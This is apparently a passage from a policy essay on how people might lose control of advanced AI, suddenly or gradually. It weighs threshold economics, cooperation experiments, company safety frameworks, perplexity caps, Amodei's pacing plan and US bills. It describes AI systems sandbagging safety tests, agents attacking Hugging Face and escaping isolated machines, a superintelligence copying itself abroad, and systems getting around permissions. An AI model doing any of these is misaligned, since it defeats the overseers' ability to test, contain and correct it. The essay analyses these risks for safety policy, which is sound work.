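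Suppose a threshold is equally likely to lie at any of 100 levels of AI capability, and developers move up one level at a time. Their first step has a 1% chance of crossing it. After 50 safe steps, the next has a 2% chance, and after 90, a 10% chance. Developers who stopped would run no further risk of this kind. If there were a 50% chance that no threshold existed, the risk per step would start at 0.5% and stay below 1%. A long safe record is therefore most reassuring to people who already thought there might be no threshold.

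Taking smaller steps helps less than it seems to. If any crossing would be equally disastrous, ten small steps carry the same total risk as one large step over the same distance, because the threshold is just as likely to lie in that stretch. Small steps are safer if warning signs appear before the threshold or if going slightly past it does less damage than going far past it. Diekert's *Threatening thresholds* models people who share a natural resource and finds that they may experiment gradually when the damage depends on how far they overshoot. They also experiment less when they value the known safe level more. By the same reasoning, the more people gain from the AI they already have, the less reason they have to find out how much further they can go.

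In economic models, the best response to an unknown threshold is usually to slow down. In Lemoine and Traeger's simulations, possible tipping points raise the best near-term carbon tax by up to 45% and lower peak warming by up to 0.5°C. In a later version, *Watch Your Step* (2014), the effect on the tax grows over time. These figures do not apply to AI, for which nobody has a comparable model of the damage.

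### When nobody notices the crossing

People might also cross a threshold without knowing it. *Acting in the Darkness* (Guillouet and Martimort, 2026) models this case. Each action brings a benefit and adds to a stock, such as carbon in the air. Once the stock passes an unknown point, a catastrophe that was previously impossible can happen at any time, but until it does, nothing looks different.

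Survival is then good news, because it means the threshold is more likely to lie ahead. In the model, this good news makes people more careful rather than bolder, because they have more reason to avoid a threshold they have probably not yet crossed.

In one example, there is a 90% chance that people have already passed the threshold at the start and a 10% chance that it lies a known distance ahead. Someone who ignored the danger would choose an activity level of 2. The best starting level is about 1.85, compared with 0.59 if the threshold were certainly ahead, because restraint is probably pointless. But if people survive for five periods, the chance that they have passed the threshold falls from 90% to about 6%. From about then on, the best policy is stricter than if they had known from the start that the threshold was ahead, because their earlier activity has brought them closer to it.

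The advice is to end restraint altogether once the stock is so large that the threshold must already have been crossed. This follows from the assumption that nothing people do after crossing it affects the risk. The advice may be wrong for AI, because people who had lost any realistic chance of regaining full control might still be able to limit the harm.

Tankov (2025) considers people who can detect that a threshold has been crossed only through unreliable measurements, and who are reluctant to cut emissions before then. Their best policy alternates between strict periods, when the danger seems more likely, and lax ones, when it seems less likely. AI rules that tightened after each incident and later relaxed could therefore be rational, although forgetfulness could produce the same pattern.

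### Experiments with a shared threshold

Most of these models have a single decision-maker, but AI companies and governments also have to worry about what others will do. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, put 400 students into groups of ten to see whether they could avoid a shared loss. Each student had €11 to spend on poker chips and €20 in reserve to cover any losses. Each could buy ten chips at €0.10 and another ten at €1. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group, but if the group bought fewer chips than a threshold, every member lost €15. Before buying, each student proposed a target for the group and made a non-binding pledge.

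When students knew that the threshold was 150 chips, 18 of 20 groups avoided the loss. Groups did just as well when they knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20. When they knew only that a spinning wheel would set the threshold somewhere between 100 and 200, all 20 groups suffered the loss. Sixteen had bought too few chips to have any chance of avoiding it, and the other four had at most a 20% chance. Among groups that knew the loss would be €15, those facing the uncertain threshold proposed more chips on average than those that knew the threshold (166 against 152) but bought about half as many (77 against 151).

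The reason is that one more chip can be worth much less to its buyer when the threshold is uncertain. If the threshold is exactly 150 and the other nine students have bought 135 chips, the last student can spend €6 on 15 chips and avoid losing €15. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, a €1 chip within that range lowers the chance of the loss by only one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the buyer, who also receives the €0.05 payment. The chip is therefore worth €2 to the group but only €0.20 to its buyer, so each student would rather leave the buying to others. Uncertainty about the threshold makes a sudden change look gradual, as averaging does in a forecast.

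By this reasoning, cooperation should fail if the range of possible thresholds is wider than about 15.8 chips, the €15 loss divided by the €0.95 net cost of an expensive chip. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this prediction with 500 students, using five ranges centred on 150 and ten groups for each range.

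| Threshold | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Students who bought at least as many chips as they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | none | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | none | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | none | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145–155 range each had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss, whereas no group in the 140–160 range avoided it. Slightly better information made a large difference near the predicted limit, but going from the widest range to a range of 30 made almost none. The figures for the exact threshold and the widest range match those in the 2012 paper, so the two papers appear to share those groups.

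Real warnings arrive partway through, after people have formed habits. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, had 240 people play a ten-round game in groups of six, where each group needed to contribute $120 to reach a threshold. Of the groups that knew the threshold, 90% reached it, compared with 30% of those that knew only that it was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, the experimenters told some groups that the range had narrowed to $108–132, and 70% of these reached the threshold. With only ten groups in each condition, the improvement from 30% to 70% was not statistically significant. A less precise warning raised the figure only to 40%.

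Knowing the threshold does not always ensure success either. In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points* (Hurlstone, White and Newell), 750 people played an online game in groups of five. When success required about three quarters of a group's money, 64% of groups succeeded if they knew the threshold and 28% if they did not. Groups that learned halfway through that they would need to contribute more than they had expected did not do significantly better than groups that did not know the threshold.

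### How far the experiments apply to companies and states

Students playing once for a few euros are a poor guide to how often governments or AI companies would cooperate. Governments bargain for years, can inspect and punish one another, and differ greatly in wealth and power. An AI company's leaders also answer to investors, and may expect a large private gain from going further than their rivals. In the game, students who bought extra chips could make up for others who bought too few, but if a single developer could cross a threshold for everyone, the others' restraint could not make up for it. The game is closer to the view that control weakens slowly and then breaks suddenly, because many small choices add up until the total matters.

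The incentive in the experiments applies to AI better than the success rates do. A company that pays the whole cost of its restraint, while the benefit is spread over everyone, has a reason to hold back only if its restraint is likely to determine whether the threshold is crossed. The experimenters never told the students that the game was about the climate, and Barrett and Dannenberg expect the same problem with space debris, antibiotic resistance and overfishing. EfD Initiative's *Climate negotiations relying on “dangerous” thresholds will not succeed* acknowledges that real negotiations are more complex but says that the basic incentive problem is the same.

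If Barrett and Dannenberg are right, better forecasts of where an AI threshold lies might do little to increase cooperation unless the forecasts were very precise. They recommend giving countries another reason to cooperate, as the Montreal Protocol on protecting the ozone layer did by restricting trade with countries that did not join.

### The self-torturer

Even if people lost control of AI gradually, they could still give up more of it than they would ever have chosen to. In *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (1990), Warren Quinn imagined someone who agrees to wear a device that passes an electric current through his body. The device has an off setting and 1,000 settings above it, and the difference between neighbouring settings is too small to feel. Each week he may turn it up by one setting and receive $10,000, but he may never turn it down.

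Every week, he has a good reason to accept, since he gains $10,000 and feels no worse. But the highest settings are agonising, and if he keeps accepting, he will end up with $10 million that he would gladly give back to return to the start. He prefers each setting to the one before it, but he prefers the first to the last, so he cannot find the best place to stop by comparing each setting with the next.

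Quinn replies that the self-torturer should choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it, even though the exact point is arbitrary. If he plans to stop at setting 100, he could just as well have chosen 99 or 101, and when he reaches 100 he will want to take one more step. He should refuse, because the argument for one more step would be just as good at 101 and at every later setting, so accepting it once removes his only protection.

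The philosopher Chrisoula Andreou applied the puzzle to pollution in *Environmental Damage and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2006). She argued that a society could ruin its environment even if its members had no conflicts of interest, because each extra bit of pollution has a negligible effect and brings a real benefit. Solving the cooperation problem in Barrett and Dannenberg's game would therefore not be enough to prevent a gradual loss of control.

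Dependence on AI could grow in the same way. Suppose a hospital has 100 nurses who can work without its AI systems, and it saves money each time it stops training one of them. Losing any one of these nurses would not determine whether the hospital could cope with a shutdown. If managers judged each saving separately, they might eventually have no such nurses left. To prevent this, they could set a minimum of 40 in advance, even though 39 would be almost as safe.

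An objection is that pain cannot rise from nothing to agony unless some of the steps make it worse, even if nobody can feel which. The self-torturer could therefore assign each step an average share of the total harm. If he would pay $30 million to escape the highest setting, each of the 1,000 steps does harm worth $30,000 on average, three times what he receives. This would show him that going all the way is a bad bargain, but not where to stop, because the early steps probably do much less harm than average. For AI, nobody can estimate even the total harm. A fixed limit requires less information, though people still have to choose one low enough to leave a margin.

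### What caution costs

Waiting can also do irreversible harm. For example, people might die because a useful medical system was delayed by a year. The OECD points out that a policy's costs can be irreversible, as can the damage it prevents. Its example is equipment with only one use, such as a fishing fleet. Henry's argument also applies to restrictions on AI. If a restriction would be very hard to lift, there is an option value in not imposing it yet.

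A rival may also go ahead while a careful company waits. In the deployment example, suppose that waiting creates a 4% chance that a less careful rival does the same harm *L*, which deploying first would have prevented. Waiting is then worth 6.3 − 0.04*L*, so it is better only if *L* is more than 45 instead of 27. If the chance were 10% or more, waiting would never be better than deploying. Companies have an interest in overestimating this chance, since a high figure justifies deploying, which they already want to do. An agreement that also restrained the rival would lower the chance and weaken the case against waiting.

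### The cost of false thresholds

Naming a threshold that does not exist can also do harm. Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025), in *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action*, argue that people often mistake the Paris Agreement's 1.5°C limit for a physical boundary, when it is a negotiated target meant to limit harm that grows with every fraction of a degree. People who believe that catastrophe begins at exactly 1.5°C may despair and stop trying once the world has passed it, or trust scientists less if nothing dramatic happens at that point.

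Much of this is still a hypothesis, as Kopp and colleagues say. Interviews and surveys suggest that participants in international climate negotiations in 2017 often confused targets with tipping points. But in one experiment, people who had read about a tipping point and people who had read about steady warming did not differ significantly in how controllable they thought climate change was.

The same mistakes are possible with AI. People who were sure that the point of no return had passed might give up on safeguards that could still work, and so might people who thought that the time left was already too short, as in Russell's earlier transition. A false threshold can also make people complacent before they reach it. A company that believed danger began at a particular level of capability might treat everything below that level as safe, even if the risk had been growing all along.

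People can set an arbitrary limit without claiming that it marks a real threshold. Managers who keep 40 trained nurses can admit that nothing special happens at 39, and if the number falls to 39, they still have good reason to stop there. But a limit that everyone knows is arbitrary lacks the deterrent in Barrett and Dannenberg's game, where students cooperated because they knew exactly where the loss began. Scientists might get more cooperation by claiming to know exactly where a threshold is, but only until somebody crossed it without disaster. If they are honest about the uncertainty, fear of the threshold will probably not be enough to make competitors respect the limit, and those who set it will need another deterrent.

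## Which limits and safeguards suit each view

In 2026, AI companies and members of the US Congress proposed several limits on how fast or how far AI should advance. Most of these limits suit one way of losing control better than the others. If people would lose control once AI reached a particular level of ability, a rule that makes companies stop below that level could prevent the loss. But it would do little to help a hospital whose staff were slowly forgetting how to work without AI.

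### Company thresholds and the risks beneath them

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework that explains how the company will test its models for dangerous abilities and act on the results. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says developers name in advance the abilities that would create intolerable risk without enough safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training to make and use a biological weapon. To test for this ability, a company might ask novices to simulate the main steps of an attack, some with the model's help and some without, and compare how often each group succeeds.

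A company may go past these thresholds if its safeguards are good enough, as OpenAI did with Astra. This procedure suits a danger that arrives with a specific ability and shows up in tests. A system planning a treacherous turn could get around the procedure by deliberately underperforming on the tests.

Risks can also add up across models that stay below the threshold. Suppose companies release 20 such models, and each has a 1% chance of causing a serious incident in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one serious incident that year is about 18%. A framework that assesses one company's models one at a time does not account for this combined risk.

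Dependence is even harder to capture because it is determined by how customers use a model. The same model might be convenient for one hospital and indispensable to another, and no test of the model would reveal the difference.

### A limit that moves

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed a different kind of limit in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI companies to agree on how far superintelligence may exceed people's abilities, and to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each threshold. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do.

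They warn that even perfectly aligned AI "may also be beyond our control" if it is vastly beyond our understanding (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). Kulveit and colleagues also think alignment would not be enough, but they worry about institutions that no longer need people.

A fixed line stays at one level of AI ability whatever happens to people, whereas Altman and Brockman's limit depends on the gap between people and AI. Suppose people's ability is 100 on some scale and they can reliably monitor models up to 20 points above themselves. The limit is then 120. If better tools let them monitor models 35 points above themselves, the limit rises to 135. If instead their skills decay and their ability falls to 90, the limit should fall to 110, but a fixed line at 120 would still allow models that nobody could reliably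 monitor.

A moving limit could therefore suit a gradual loss of control better than a fixed line, if it can tighten. The published accounts describe only how it might loosen. Tightening it would mean withdrawing models that people already use, which would get harder every year as people came to depend on them. If "human abilities" includes what people can do with AI's help, growing dependence on AI would also make people look more capable and so raise the limit.

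A limit that can move is also easier to loosen one small step at a time. Quinn's self-torturer avoids this danger by choosing a stopping point in advance. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that "there are no limits". That is too harsh if companies must prove their safeguards before each step. But the limit will not restrain companies until somebody settles where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, and what would happen to one that did not. Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman do not answer these questions.

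### Perplexity as a yardstick

Companies need a shared measure to set a shared limit, and OpenAI favours *perplexity*, which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed the week before. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text. A perplexity of 8 means that its predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely options, so lower scores are better. Developers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity, called *loss*. A fall in perplexity from 8 to 7 is a fall in loss from about 2.08 to 1.95.

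Under Pachocki's plan, companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and no company would cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR staff member who thinks this is much better than limiting computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. A company that trained a better model on the same number of chips would stay within a limit on computing power, but the model's perplexity would show the improvement.

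Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. He thinks loss is an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but that a limit based on it would miss much of what makes models capable, be easy to game and push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, teaches models to solve science problems and write code but doesn't affect the loss measured in pretraining. A company at the limit could therefore move computing power from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

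In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov used models whose weights are public to estimate how much this matters. Among models of equal perplexity, scores on a broad index of AI abilities still rose 52% as fast as the best open models' scores, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If that held for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of AI progress. Ivanov is unsure it would, especially if a cap left later training as one of the few ways to improve.

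Halving the speed of progress would help most if the decline was already slow. In the simple model where recovery becomes less likely with each doubling of capability, slowing progress to 52% of its old speed would stretch a 7.3-year fall in the chance of recovery to about 14 years. It would stretch a 4.4-month fall to about 8.4 months, which is still far too short for a legislature that needs two years to pass a law.

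Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes watching AI development more directly through three measures: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents' actions, and how the company divides its computing power. The second comes closest to measuring control. A company's perplexity could stay constant while it loses the ability to supervise its agents. All three describe events inside AI companies, so they would miss dependence on AI elsewhere.

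### Amodei's plan to gain time

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He said he had changed his mind partly because progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. The attack on Hugging Face had also alarmed him. He worries that within 6 to 12 months (about March to September 2027), a group of agents as misaligned as those in the attack but more capable could take over the whole internet with a lasting *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers, and might do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

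His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination raises legal difficulties and would need government support.
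- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

Amodei hopes for "an extra year or two" before models reach critical abilities, but he does not want to halt training. He thinks researchers could use the time well because current models are good enough to learn from. He says slowing down made little sense in 2023 because models then were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out cyberattacks.

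This assumes that lessons from today's models will carry over to stronger ones, which Christiano expects and Yudkowsky doubts. If Yudkowsky is right, the extra time will help little. It may also not be enough. In the earlier illustration of Russell's point, researchers needed 12 years and had 8, so two more would still leave them two years short. Slower progress at the leading companies would not stop other firms from handing over work to the models they already had, so the plan does least for those who fear gradual disempowerment, although Amodei expects the delay to give the public more time to deliberate.

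The objection from competition applies to Amodei himself. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agrees that an unregulated race is dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning it and is preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. A company in the lead might gain from a slowdown that kept its rivals behind, even if its chief executive's fears were sincere.

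*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) partly answers this objection by outlining legislation based on risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing. Amodei still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he also disclosed a delay to training at Anthropic. OpenAI had already stopped training and testing its most capable models for a time in September, and said that this hurt its competitive position. Both companies have shown that they can slow down briefly and alone, but neither case shows how long one could do so while its rivals carried on.

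### Three proposals in Congress

Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects better prospects once Democrats take control of both chambers in January, though the White House may resist.

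*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares three major proposals as they stood on 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The proposals differ in when their other main measures would take effect.

| Proposal | When it mainly acts | Distinctive measures |
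|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Continuously | Audits, incident reports and ongoing assessments in the July text; no binding federal safety standards in the revised one |
| MONITOR Act | At release | Government approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | During development and after harm | Government evaluators inside companies, possible limits on the growth of capabilities, and liability for models' unintended actions against third parties |

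Requiring approval at release suits models that become dangerous when many people can use them, but it comes too late for models that are dangerous inside the company. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and in the story *AI 2027*, people pass the point of no return because of systems that OpenBrain uses internally. A regulator approving models one by one would also have trouble refusing the model that made the country slightly too dependent on AI.

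Continuous duties cover more than a single test at release, because regular assessments could reveal a trend that one test would miss. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that requirements in the July version of the FRONTIER Act would vary with the size of the developer. But a report of worsening results changes little unless somebody has to act on it, and the revised bill lacks binding standards.

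Liability gives companies a reason to prevent harms that courts can later make them pay for. If people permanently lost control, there might be no working courts. The damages from even a survivable disaster could exceed what a company owns, and a company facing bankruptcy has nothing more to lose by causing further damage. The SAFE AI Act's liability covers *unintended* actions, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe people losing influence to systems that do what their owners want.

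Even a well-designed law could take effect too late. Transformer reports that most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would start in July 2028, about ten months after the end of the period that worries Amodei.

Enforcement would also need tests and trained assessors that mostly do not exist, a criticism the Institute for Security and Technology makes of a regulatory framework that OpenAI proposed to policymakers. OpenAI described in much more detail how federal rules would override state ones than how regulators would define thresholds, measure models or set up assessment bodies. In another statement, OpenAI calls for shared standards on when development should slow or stop, which would be the hardest of these definitions to write.

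### Safeguards for losses that build up

Kasirzadeh recommends central oversight of the few systems that could cause a decisive catastrophe, combined with distributed monitoring of harms that accumulate. For example, an energy regulator might watch for attacks on the grid while an election authority watches for faked content. Kasirzadeh suggests setting thresholds for such harms from risk assessments, past trends and expert judgement. These thresholds would also move, but she would revise them as society changes rather than as the gap between people and AI changes.

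The two parts are hard to join. In her scenario, the danger comes from harms that reinforce one another, but each local monitor would detect only the harms in its own area. Something similar happened at Hugging Face, where nobody connected the alerts from the security tools. Distributed monitoring would need a central body that received every monitor's findings and had the authority to respond.

Stix and colleagues would control what organisations let AI systems do. An operator can restrict a system's tools and permissions without knowing how capable it is, and such restrictions could help maintain the "perennial" suspension of loss of control that they describe.

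This advice suits the view that slow weakening ends in a sudden break, because it makes any trigger less likely to succeed. But competition leads organisations to grant more and more access, as Stix and colleagues themselves describe. Agents can also get around restrictions, as OpenAI's did when they reached the internet from supposedly isolated machines. Under the gradual view, perfect suspension would not be enough, because systems that always stayed within their permissions could still take over most of the work that gives people leverage.

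Kulveit and colleagues therefore suggest protecting human influence, for example by requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting AI systems' ownership of assets, and taxing AI revenues to support people and subsidise their participation in key sectors. They also suggest faster and more representative democratic processes, and AI delegates that would faithfully argue for people's interests. These measures might slow a gradual loss of control but would hardly hinder a superintelligence that had secretly copied itself abroad. The delegates would also add to people's dependence on AI.

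Cost is the main obstacle to all of them, because a firm that pays to keep people in its decisions has the same reason to leave restraint to others that the students had in Barrett and Dannenberg's game. Governments could make every firm in a country pay, but foreign competitors would still avoid the cost.

### Measures that help on every view

Rehearsing a shutdown, and making sure society could cope with one, helps whether control would be lost suddenly or gradually. If a system escaped, a practised team could act before the system gained access to other machines. If people were becoming dependent on AI, regular drills would show which skills were being lost while some people could still teach them. A society that could manage without AI for a few weeks would also be better able to survive a shock.

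A rehearsal might also have shown OpenAI, before the Hugging Face attack did, how long it would take to find every running version of a model. Switching off a service for one day a year loses about 0.3% of its annual output, and the operator must also pay to train staff to work without it. Critical services could start with brief partial drills, because a careless full drill might hurt people. Drills do nothing about hidden copies outside the operator's reach.

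Avoiding dependence on a single AI system is more expensive, because an organisation has to maintain an alternative that it rarely needs. A hospital that pays two suppliers gains little protection if both use the same underlying model, because a flaw in that model could affect both, as with safeguards that share a weakness. The alternative is most useful if it does not depend on AI at all.

Independent monitoring also helps on every view, but the places to monitor differ. Evaluators inside AI companies, as in Amodei's first step, could examine models long before release, when a decisive loss of control might begin. To detect a gradual loss, they would also need access to hospitals, banks and ministries. Evaluators also need someone to act on their reports, or their warnings may be set aside, as OpenAI's staff did with an alert in June.

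### Measures that help on one view and harm on another

Putting the most advanced AI into one closely guarded government project would appeal to people who fear a sudden loss of control, because it would leave fewer sets of weights to steal and fewer rivals racing one another. People who fear gradual disempowerment would worry about it concentrating power in a small group that needed everyone else less and less. It would also create a single point of failure.

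Releasing models openly would let hospitals and small countries run their own systems, so no single company could make demands by threatening to cut off their access. Hugging Face used an open model to investigate the attack when commercial ones refused to help. But nobody can recall an open model, so if one proved dangerous, no government could regain control of it. The balance depends on the model's abilities, and a policy could reasonably favour open release for weaker models and forbid it for stronger ones. A capability threshold suits that decision well because releasing weights is a single, irreversible act.

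Using AI for defence could find software flaws before attackers do, preventing the shocks that end a slow weakening of human control. It also increases dependence on AI, and if the defending systems were misaligned, they might help the attacker, as they do in one ending of *AI 2027*. Requiring a person to approve every defensive action would protect human control but slow the response, which matters against agents as fast as those that attacked Hugging Face. A compromise would let defensive systems isolate a machine immediately but require a person's approval for any action they could not reverse.

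By Gruetzemacher's argument, generators in hospitals would make leaders more willing to order a blackout in an extreme emergency. Generators at data centres would keep a runaway AI operating during the blackout until their fuel ran out. A rule requiring backup power at all critical infrastructure, including data centres, would therefore make a blackout less harmful but also less likely to stop the AI.
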